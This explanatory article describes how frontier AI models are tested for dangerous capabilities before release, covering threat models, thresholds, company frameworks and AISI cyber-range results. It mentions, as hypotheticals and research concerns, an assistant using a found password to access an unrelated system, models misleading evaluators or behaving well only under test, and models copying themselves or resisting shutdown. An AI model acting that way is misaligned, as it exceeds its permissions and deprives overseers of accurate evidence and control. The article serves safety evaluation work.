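# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before deployment: test design, independent evaluators and the search for flaws

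## What a pre-deployment assessment has to find out

A pre-deployment assessment is done before a developer releases an AI model, to find out what harm the model could do or help people do, and how reliably it behaves as its developer and users intend. Developers test their own models, and some also let government institutes, academics and specialist non-profits test them. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.

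Assessment is necessary because developers do not choose a modern model's abilities one by one. They train it on large amounts of text and computer code, usually starting with the task of predicting the next word or piece of a word, and it develops broad abilities that nobody specified beforehand. Overall performance has tended to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and unscrambling words, that improved quite suddenly. Other researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Either way, a model might excel at far more tasks than anyone could test, so an assessor has to choose which ones to test.

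### Frontier models and checkpoints

The models at issue are *frontier models*, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anderljung and colleagues define them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is one that its developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Because of the word "could", the definition includes models whose dangers nobody has yet confirmed. This makes it awkward for a regulator, who would have to judge how dangerous a model is likely to be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. The group acknowledged this problem, and some of its members preferred to define frontier models by the attempt to develop new and broad capabilities.

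Two months earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had defined a frontier model more loosely, as one that is close to or above the average ability of the best existing models and differs from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. EU legislators chose a criterion that is easier to measure, the amount of computation used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Models behind the frontier may also come to exceed this threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice wrote it with about 5 to 15 companies in mind, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

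Training a frontier model can take several months, and developers commonly save copies, called *checkpoints*, along the way to track its progress. Anderljung and colleagues suggest testing some of these copies for danger, since thieves could steal a model before its training is complete. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) uses "checkpoint" more loosely, for any stage at which testing takes place. It proposes that developers test earlier or similar models before training begins, then the new model during training, after training, and at regular intervals once it is in use.

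The version of the model that testers use affects what they can learn. Shevlane and colleagues warn that results from the end of a long development process will probably reveal little about the underlying model, especially if the developer has by then trained it to behave safely. After such training, a model may decline to answer a question that it is still capable of answering.

### Two questions

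An assessment asks which dangerous capabilities the model has or could gain, and how controllable it is.

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could cause severe harm or substantially assist it. Shevlane and colleagues drew up a list of nine, which they did not claim was complete:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
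- AI development
- situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training, under test or in real use
- self-proliferation, meaning the ability to break out of its environment and run copies of itself elsewhere

Most of these capabilities would help an attacker. Situational awareness is on the list because it would help a model working against its developers to escape their oversight. The riskiest cases combine several capabilities, and a human user can sometimes supply one that the model lacks.

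Whether an ability counts as dangerous also depends on what people can do without the model. Anderljung and colleagues argue that if instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, an assessor should measure the model against that baseline. The aim is to measure *uplift*, which is how much more successful a person is with the model than with the other resources available.

The phrase "or could gain" is there because a model's abilities can grow after training. Users give it tools such as a search engine, train it further on specialised data, or find better ways to phrase a request. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it solved problems markedly better when prompted to reason step by step, with no change to the model itself. An assessor therefore tries to estimate what a determined user might later get out of a model,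 as well as what it does on the first attempt. This requires *elicitation*, the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

*Controllability* is the extent to which a model reliably does what its developer and user intend. Some failures are ordinary, such as inventing facts or producing offensive text by accident. Others are much harder to detect, such as a model misleading its evaluators about what it can do. Anderljung and colleagues expected controllability to be harder to test than dangerous capabilities. One reason to agree is that a single successful demonstration proves a model can do something, but a reliable model has to behave as intended in every setting where people will use it, including settings no tester thought of. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that says, when asked, that it does not object to being shut down. Its answer is weak evidence of how it would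 act if it had a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown.

Because the second question is hard to answer, they propose a cautious rule for the first. Developers should assume that somebody will misuse the model or that it will act against their intentions, and treat it as highly dangerous if its abilities would then be enough to cause extreme harm. The burden is on the developer to show that neither will happen.

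### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Suppose a company is about to start selling a coding assistant. Testers give it a large program, and it finds a hidden security flaw that would let an intruder in. Finding such flaws is a capability, and it is the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

A customer asks the assistant to speed up a slow database query. In most runs, the assistant does so and stops. In a few, it finds a password in a file and uses it to open a system unrelated to the task. The assistant's *propensity* for this behavior is how often it does this when it could have kept to the task.

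*Safeguards* are the measures the company takes to limit harm from what the assistant can do. The company may filter the assistant's output, monitor accounts for suspicious use, sell the strongest version only to vetted customers, or train the assistant to refuse requests to break into other people's systems.

Evidence about one of these is poor evidence about the others. If the assistant refuses to attack a website, the testers learn something about a safeguard but nothing about the assistant's skill, which an attacker might still be able to use by rewording the request. A filter that stops every malicious customer may not help with the stray password, because the customer in that case asked for something innocent. An assistant that never misbehaves on its own is still dangerous if a thief copies it and trains the refusals away.

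The early literature did not separate capabilities, propensities and safeguards as clearly. Anderljung and colleagues counted the refusal of harmful requests as part of controllability. UK government officials gave a model's ability to copy itself to other computers as an example of a controllability problem, although by their own description it is a capability. The EU's current *Safety & Security Chapter* lists capabilities and propensities separately, adds a third group for circumstances such as access to tools and the number of users, and treats the testing of safeguards as a separate task. These categories affect how people interpret test results. A high refusal rate may reassure someone who sees it as part of the model's character, but someone who sees it as a safeguard will want to know how much effort it takes to bypass.

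### Where the approach came from

Developers were already testing models for racial and gender bias, truthfulness and offensive language when Shevlane and colleagues published their paper in May 2023. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics and non-profit researchers. They proposed extending this testing to much greater harms, meaning tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable social and political disruption. The results would inform decisions about whether to continue training a model, whether and how to release it, what to report to outsiders and how tightly to secure it.

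A few such tests already existed. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and its outside testers had examined GPT-4's skill in cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Such tests can do harm. ARC's testers had GPT-4 write deceptive messages that went to a real worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs.

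Shevlane and colleagues call evaluation necessary but "not sufficient". They warn that nobody can foresee every route to disaster, that a model might behave well because it is being tested, and that people may trust a good result more than they should. They also leave out harms that depend mainly on how society responds to AI, and tests of a model reveal little about those harms.

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues turned the idea into a proposal for regulation. They started from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread. Their examples of spread include LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and shared with researchers who applied for it. Within a week, people had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several public websites, so Meta could not have recalled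 them even if later tests had found the model dangerous.

They proposed four standards that developers should meet at a minimum:

1. Assess the risks thoroughly, using tests of dangerous capabilities and controllability.
2. Bring in outside experts to scrutinise the model independently.
3. Follow set rules that tie the manner of release to the assessed risk, along a scale of four classes that runs from no special restriction to no release.
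4. Monitor the model after release and respond to what comes to light, for instance by repeating a lighter assessment every three months.

The principle was not very contentious among specialists. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 98% agreed at least somewhat that leading developers should carry out risk assessments and dangerous capability tests before release. Agreement that tests should take place leaves open what a good one looks like, and on this Anderljung and colleagues found the methods of the day wanting. They named eight properties that evaluations should come to have:

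- *Standardized*: evaluators can apply the test consistently to different models.
- *Objective*: the result relies as little as possible on the evaluator's judgement.
- *Efficient*: the test is cheap to perform.
- *Privacy-preserving*: the developer has to disclose little proprietary or sensitive material.
- *Automatable*: the test needs little human input.
- *Safe to perform*: for example, testers run it in a sealed-off or simulated environment.
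- *Strongly indicative*: the result is good evidence that the model does or does not have the dangerous capability.
- *Legitimate*: where a test involves difficult trade-offs, a properly accountable process settles them.

A test can have some desirable qualities and lack others. A multiple-choice quiz on virology is cheap, safe, objective and easy to automate, but it may provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

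*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Thornton Smith and colleagues, November 2023) covers the second of the four standards. It uses "external scrutiny" to mean having people who do not work for the developer help evaluate its models. They can check the developer's claims and find things the developer missed or had reasons not to look for. The paper sets out six requirements for doing this well, under the name ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Independence is required because a developer that controls an evaluator's pay, questions or publications can influence the findings.

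### Standardized tests and a searching attitude

The two lists, published four months apart with Markus Anderljung as first author of both, are in tension. A standardized test uses tasks and scoring that are fixed in advance and applied the same way to every model. A *searching attitude* means looking creatively for unknown flaws and abilities instead of checking a list. A tester who searches chooses each step based on what they have just found. This depends on the tester's judgement, which an objective test is meant to remove, so two capable testers may do quite different things and reach different findings.

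The second paper is compatible with the first. It accepts that benchmarks are easy to standardize and often highly informative, and objects only that a known list cannot reveal every risk. Shevlane and colleagues had already included "fault-finding", a deliberate search for cases in which a model does something worrying, among the qualities of a good set of tests. UK government officials encountered the same problem in decision-making. They wanted developers to define danger levels through observations so specific that different observers would agree on whether a model had reached them. But they acknowledged that no such set of observations was likely to catch every identified risk reliably, and recommended also considering unexpected findings from exploratory work.

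Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to both reproducible evaluations and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, includes both in its example of a company safety framework. The chapter of the Code containing these commitments applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act obligations behind it are mandatory. The rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

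A developer asked to do both kinds of testing still needs to know what to do when the results conflict. For example, a model might score safely on every fixed test while one red-teamer, a tester whose job is to make it fail, has a single alarming transcript. Anderljung, Thornton Smith and colleagues suggest that standards should specify the objectives of an evaluation and leave the methods open. Evaluators would then at least be answering the same question, though their results could not be compared in a table of scores.

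### The order of the work

An assessment starts with a *threat*. For the coding assistant, this might be a criminal with little training who uses the assistant to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. A *threat model* describes the attack step by step and identifies the points where the assistant would make a difference. Testers use it to work out which abilities matter.

Next the developer sets a *threshold*, the level of ability at which it will add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. It does this before seeing any results so that it can't change the threshold to suit them and outsiders can hold it to what it promised. The *test* then measures how close the assistant gets to that level. The next step is a *search* for anything the threat model left out, such as the assistant's habit of using passwords it finds. In an *outside check*, people with no stake in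 the launch date repeat some of the work and try things the company did not.

The last step is deciding whether to go ahead. Companies that have signed the EU Code commit to going ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. If the risks are too high, the company has to withhold or restrict the model, strengthen its protections as needed, and repeat the assessment.

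## Choosing what to test and where to set the threshold

"Risk of cyberattack" is too broad to test for directly. It covers thousands of different attacks by different people, and a model might help with some and be useless for others. A developer has to narrow the risk down to something testers can observe, usually through threat modelling, a method borrowed from computer security and national security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how AI companies apply this method to cyberattacks. The Forum is a non-profit backed by leading AI companies, and its report draws on discussions among experts from its member firms.

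### From a feared harm to a measurable ability

The developer first describes the criminal who wants to use the coding assistant to lock a hospital's records for ransom, and the harm that would follow. This attacker works alone, has a few thousand dollars and knows no more about security than an ordinary office worker. The hospital has to cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere. These assumptions affect every later step, because a gang of experienced hackers would get stuck at different points. The Frontier Model Forum suggests finding scenarios worth modelling by starting from the worst outcomes and drawing on expert surveys, workshops and past attacks such as NotPetya, malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017.

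An attack on one hospital would do too little harm to meet the thresholds in most company frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The developer therefore has to explain how the harm would grow to that scale. One criminal might attack hundreds of hospitals at once, or thousands of beginners might attack one each. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies have not yet settled how to count help that adds up across many novice attackers, as opposed to help that lets one attacker do enormous damage.

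Next the developer lists the steps of the attack, a sequence that security specialists call a *kill chain*. In outline, the criminal has to choose a hospital, get into one of its computers, gain control of the wider network unnoticed, lock the records and collect the ransom.

The developer then uses incident reports and specialists' advice to find the steps at which such people fail today. Suppose these suggest that beginners often get into a single computer but rarely get any further, because every network is different and ready-made tools stop working when something unexpected happens. Gaining control of the network is then the bottleneck, and help with steps the criminal can already manage adds little.

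The developer then considers which bottlenecks the assistant could remove. It may be good at working out why a program failed and trying something else, which the beginner can't do, but little use for collecting the ransom if that depends on accomplices. A model can also matter by making a step cheaper for people who could already manage it. For its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind looked at how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks.

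The last step is to write a threshold precise enough that two people looking at the same results would agree on whether it had been reached. "The assistant significantly helps beginners attack hospitals" is too vague. A more usable version would describe a simulated hospital network and its defences. The assistant would reach the threshold if people with no security training used it to gain control of the network within a week in at least 30% of attempts, while similar people with only a search engine and older software succeeded in under 5%. These numbers are invented, and choosing real ones requires judging how much extra risk is tolerable.

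Other developers divide the problem differently. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses each threat by the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each threshold as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to follow one of them.

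All of these methods depend on somebody first thinking of the path. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and the software around them. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The Frontier Model Forum recommends updating threat models as new evidence comes in, including reports of real incidents. This helps with attacks that somebody has already tried, but less with the first attack of a new kind.

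### Comparing the model with what people already have

The hospital threshold compares two groups because it is meant to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people can achieve without it (the *counterfactual baseline*). A trial with two such groups is the most direct way to measure this.

A baseline is useful because it focuses attention on harm that a decision about the model could affect. Textbooks explain how diseases spread, and security courses teach how intruders work. A company that treated all such information as dangerous would make its model much less useful to students and nurses while doing little to stop attackers, who could look it up elsewhere.

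Companies choose different baselines. OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline for its misuse thresholds excludes generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or code. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, refers to help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". On a plain reading, those tools include public AI models, so Amazon's baseline rises whenever anyone releases a better one.

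A rising baseline can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose 10% of beginners succeed at an attack with the tools of 2021, and each new model raises the figure by five percentage points. A company treats any gain of more than ten points as unacceptable. If it compares each model with the previous one, no release exceeds the limit, even though 40% of beginners succeed after six releases. Comparing every model with the 2021 tools would instead show a gain of 15 points at the third release, which is over the limit.

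A fixed date avoids this problem but becomes harder to use as time passes. Search engines now show answers written by AI, and many volunteers for a trial will have learned things from chatbots, so it is hard to assemble a group that works as people did in 2021. Defences have also changed, so a large gain over the attackers of 2021 may overstate or understate the harm a model would do now.

Even when the baseline for the threshold is fixed, rival models can affect the later decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that if other public models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations", releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really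 changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

These clauses have some logic, because if criminals can already use an equally capable model with no protections, holding back a second one protects hardly anyone. But two companies could each cite the other's model as a reason to relax, and the least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone. A second unprotected model also gives attackers an alternative if the first developer tightens its controls. A developer could guard against both needless restriction and this mutual relaxation by reporting the gain since a fixed date alongside the gain over models already in public use.

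### The thresholds companies have set

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published policies for managing severe risks, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities.

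A company could base its threshold on something other than capabilities. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while the probability of a disaster is what people care about but very hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common choice for cyber risk because they are a compromise between the two. Some companies, such as Meta, instead describe an outcome and assess how much the model contributes to it.

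OpenAI first decides which kinds of capability to track at all. OpenAI applies five criteria to the risk a capability creates:

- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm would be large enough to meet the company's definition of severe harm.
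- *Net new*: people could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using existing tools without frontier AI.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the harm is felt at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Others, including nuclear weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, are listed for further research. A drawback of the second criterion is that a danger nobody yet knows how to test gets less formal attention, however severe it might be. OpenAI's list also differs from Google's. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, while Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A separate OpenAI document, written to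 meet Californian and European requirements, does cover harmful manipulation.

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area it tracks. *High* capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with them. *Critical* capabilities create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI requires safeguards even while the model is in development. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once people connect it to the right equipment.

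Google calls its main thresholds *Critical Capability Levels*, which are levels at which a model without added protections "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Unlike OpenAI, Google does not distinguish between known and new weapons in this definition, and its glossary gives no number for "severe".

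Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for novel ones. An earlier version of its policy, quoted by METR, put more weight on who was receiving the help. Its lower threshold was significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and its upper one was substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Tests involving novel weapons are harder to design, because there is no known correct answer to mark the model's work against.

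These definitions depend heavily on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves how much uplift counts as significant, which makes it difficult to compare companies. Suppose beginners using the coding assistant meet the hospital threshold described earlier. The simulated network ran some outdated software, and the assistant exploited only flaws that were already public. The table shows the effect of wording by applying several definitions to this result, using the Forum's quotations for Amazon and Meta.

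| Cyber threshold | What it requires | What the hospital result would show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Unclear. Assessors would have to decide whether the network was reasonably hardened and whether helping a beginner removes such a bottleneck |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human intervention, the model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal | Not reached on this evidence. A person took part, and the flaws were known |
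| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | Unclear. The answer depends on how many criminals would try this and how many hospitals are as vulnerable |
| Amazon | The model gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Not reached on this evidence, because the flaws were known |
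| Meta, Cyber 1 | The model automates the complete takeover of a corporate-scale network protected to best-practice standards | Not reached on this evidence. The software was outdated, and a person took part |

There are reasons to leave room for judgement. In its framework, quoted by METR, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the understanding of these risks is still developing. A company that committed to a particular test score might find a year later that the test was a bad guide to the danger. But outsiders can't easily check a conclusion that rests on the company's judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of OpenAI's capability tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for continuing to rely on internal judgement with limited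 accountability to outsiders.

Assessors sometimes cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. While still testing its Astra model, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical capabilities. A policy therefore needs rules for when a model may have crossed a threshold, as well as for when it has. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the definitions above may change.

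### Alert thresholds and safety margins

Developers test models at intervals, so a model can reach a threshold between tests and the developer may find out too late. Google DeepMind (2024) planned from the start to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to warn it before a model became dangerous. Google now sets *alert thresholds* slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

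Google publishes no formula for the gap, but a simple version would be

A = C − rT − e

where C is the test score that corresponds to the dangerous level, r is the fastest rate at which scores are likely to rise, T is the time between assessments and e is an allowance for error in the test. If the dangerous level is 80 points, scores rise by up to 3 points a month, the developer tests every four months and the allowance is 5 points, the alert belongs at 63. If progress doubles in speed, the developer has to lower the alert to 51 or test every two months. Google takes both approaches, adjusting its alerts or testing more often when the pace of progress makes the buffer inadequate.

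The allowance for error matters because attackers may work harder than testers to draw out a model's abilities. Google makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into using its models for it than Google does itself, so it may also use its own researchers' progress as evidence.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the dangerous level and prepares a response. A model can stay between the two levels for some time. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as quoted by ConductAtlas, reports that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but did not give enough uplift to reach the Critical Capability Level. If the risk is still acceptable and the dangerous level is still distant, Google may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the original test turns out to have been too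 easy. But outsiders who see only the new threshold can't tell whether the company moved it for that reason or because the old one was inconvenient, so the company needs to publish its reasons too.

Alerts are especially important when a threshold describes something that has already happened. Google's first threshold for AI research is that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than in the past. By the time anyone could confirm this, the acceleration would be under way. OpenAI also defines Critical self-improvement partly by a past result: a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The definition also includes a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent. OpenAI uses the High level as an earlier milestone, by which the company should have made significant progress on security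 and safety research.

The EU Code requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached, METR notes. A company whose model has reached every tier on its list must therefore add a new one.

### Matching the scrutiny to the risk

A full assessment takes a lot of expert time, and developers often release new versions of their models. *Proportionality* means giving the most scrutiny to the models that are most capable or that differ most from those already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests filtering models first by training compute, then comparing them with a reference model to see whether their general capability has changed materially. OpenAI runs automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and has experts conduct occasional "deep dives" to check that those tests measure the right things.

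Google runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, although it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it starts with a quicker check of the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores, which sometimes includes a light version of the danger tests. It repeats the full assessment if the model has gained abilities that could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

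Companies can also set thresholds for smaller harms and match protections to the risk. In April 2026 Google added *Tracked Capability Levels*, which cover significant but not severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels when it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google also recommends much stronger security for a model that could fully automate Google's AI research teams than for one that could assist cyberattacks. It argues that automated defences could limit the damage if the second model were stolen, so the benefit of the strictest security would not justify the harm to innovation.

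A quick check may miss something important. For example, further training on security data could make a model much better at attacks while barely changing its general benchmark scores. Many small updates could also add up to a large one, as with the rising baseline. Google deals with this second problem by comparing each new version with the last fully assessed one, so that small gains are counted together.

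## Building capability tests and containing them

Once a developer has set a threshold, it needs to test whether a model has reached it. For the hospital attack, it could ask the assistant questions about network security, set it short hacking exercises, give it a simulated hospital network to attack, or recruit beginners and see how far they get with its help. These options are listed roughly in order of increasing cost and realism.

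### Forms of test

*Question sets* test a model's knowledge. Testers give the model hundreds of questions, and software marks the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, often before their release. Automated tests like these take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024. A high score means that the model can answer questions on the material correctly, but a beginner using it might still not know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or manage the practical work.

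Developers can usually stop testing a model if it does consistently worse on the relevant questions than a model they have already judged safe to release, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The questions have to cover the whole threat, though. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others.

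*Short agent tasks* test whether a model can use what it knows. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the agent has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. Marking is easy because the agent either finds the text or does not. AISI has 96 short cyber tasks, ranging from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that require ten years' experience. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task on a group of tasks it solved every time.

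Passing a test shows that the model has a particular skill, but a real attack combines dozens of skills over hours or days. A model may fail only because the testers stopped too soon. They usually limit the number of *tokens* (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and a model that fails within the limit might succeed with more.

*Long simulated environments* test whether a model can carry out a whole plan. In cybersecurity, these are *cyber ranges*, networks of computers that experts build for practice attacks. One long attempt by Opus 4.6 on an AISI range cost roughly $85. Building a range costs more, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI's hardest took five months to build.

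A model that completes a range could probably attack a similar real network. A poor result is harder to interpret, because a model that gets stuck on one step may never reach the later ones. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range that involves attacking industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* draws no conclusion about its skill at attacking the industrial equipment.

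*Controlled trials with people*, such as the two-group comparison in the hospital threshold, measure uplift directly. A large difference between the groups is strong evidence that the model would help people like the participants with similar work. If the trial finds no difference, the model may be useless for the task, the participants may have used it badly, or the trial may have had too few people to detect a benefit. AISI considers such trials too slow and demanding to run for every capability of concern.

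Developers and institutes therefore use simple tests to decide when to run more demanding ones. AISI's 2024 plan starts with automated tests. Concerning or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of manual testing, and then to several weeks of expert probing and perhaps a human trial. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar progression. A developer might first quiz the assistant, then test whether it can get a beginner past the step that usually stops them, gaining control of the network. The developer would simulate the whole attack only if it can. AISI listed as an open question how far testers can rely on the simple tests to catch every model that needs closer study.

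Even the realistic tests are limited. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to make a test's results informative about other settings.

### Human baselines and marking

A score of 60% means little until the developer knows how people do on the same test. Which people to compare with depends on the threat model. Experts' scores show how hard the task is, and scores from beginners working without the AI assistant give a baseline for measuring how much it helps. AISI lists other choices that affect the comparison, such as whether participants may use the internet, how long they have and whether they have a reason to try hard.

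Testers can also compare tasks by how long they take experts. AISI uses these times to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed people on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It had the fewest timings for long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

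Marking is simple when an answer is either right or wrong. Open-ended questions reveal more about a model, but the answers are harder to mark. AISI has specialists write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer must contain, and a second AI model marks each answer against it. Human experts mark a sample to check the second model's judgement.

A small error rate in the grader can matter. Suppose it passes 95% of the answers an expert would pass, and also 10% of those an expert would fail. If p is the true share of good answers, the average reported score is

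0.95p + 0.10(1 − p)

A model with a true score of 30% would appear to score 35.5%, and a model that got everything wrong would still score 10%. Testers who know both error rates can calculate the true score. The correction fails if the rates change from one model to the next, for instance because a newer model writes wrong answers more persuasively.

Testers can also give credit for partial progress. If the assistant breaks into the hospital's network but never locks the records, a pass-or-fail test gives it the same zero as a model that never got in. Marks for intermediate steps show how close the model is to the threshold, which the developer needs to know for an early warning. AISI writes up its methods and even drafts its report before it receives the model, to avoid choosing the marking scheme after seeing the results.

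### A simulated attack on a company

AISI built its range The Last Ones to test whether a model could carry out an entire attack on a company network. The range has about 20 computers in four connected sections. The agent starts with no passwords and must reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and the agent has standard security tools and shortens the record of its earlier work when it runs out of room. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

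Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10 in AISI's results. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the improvement came from the three attempts that got past the hard part and finished.

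By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The model's name had not changed, so a developer that tested only the first checkpoint would have underestimated the second. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, up from the 2 of 10 that The Decoder had reported earlier.

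Other models soon caught up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI together assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 finished the range in one attempt in ten and reached step 17 on average. Four other publicly released models had already finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 attempts out of 10.

These results apply to a poorly defended network. Nobody was monitoring it for attacks, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network, but could not say how it would perform against good defences.

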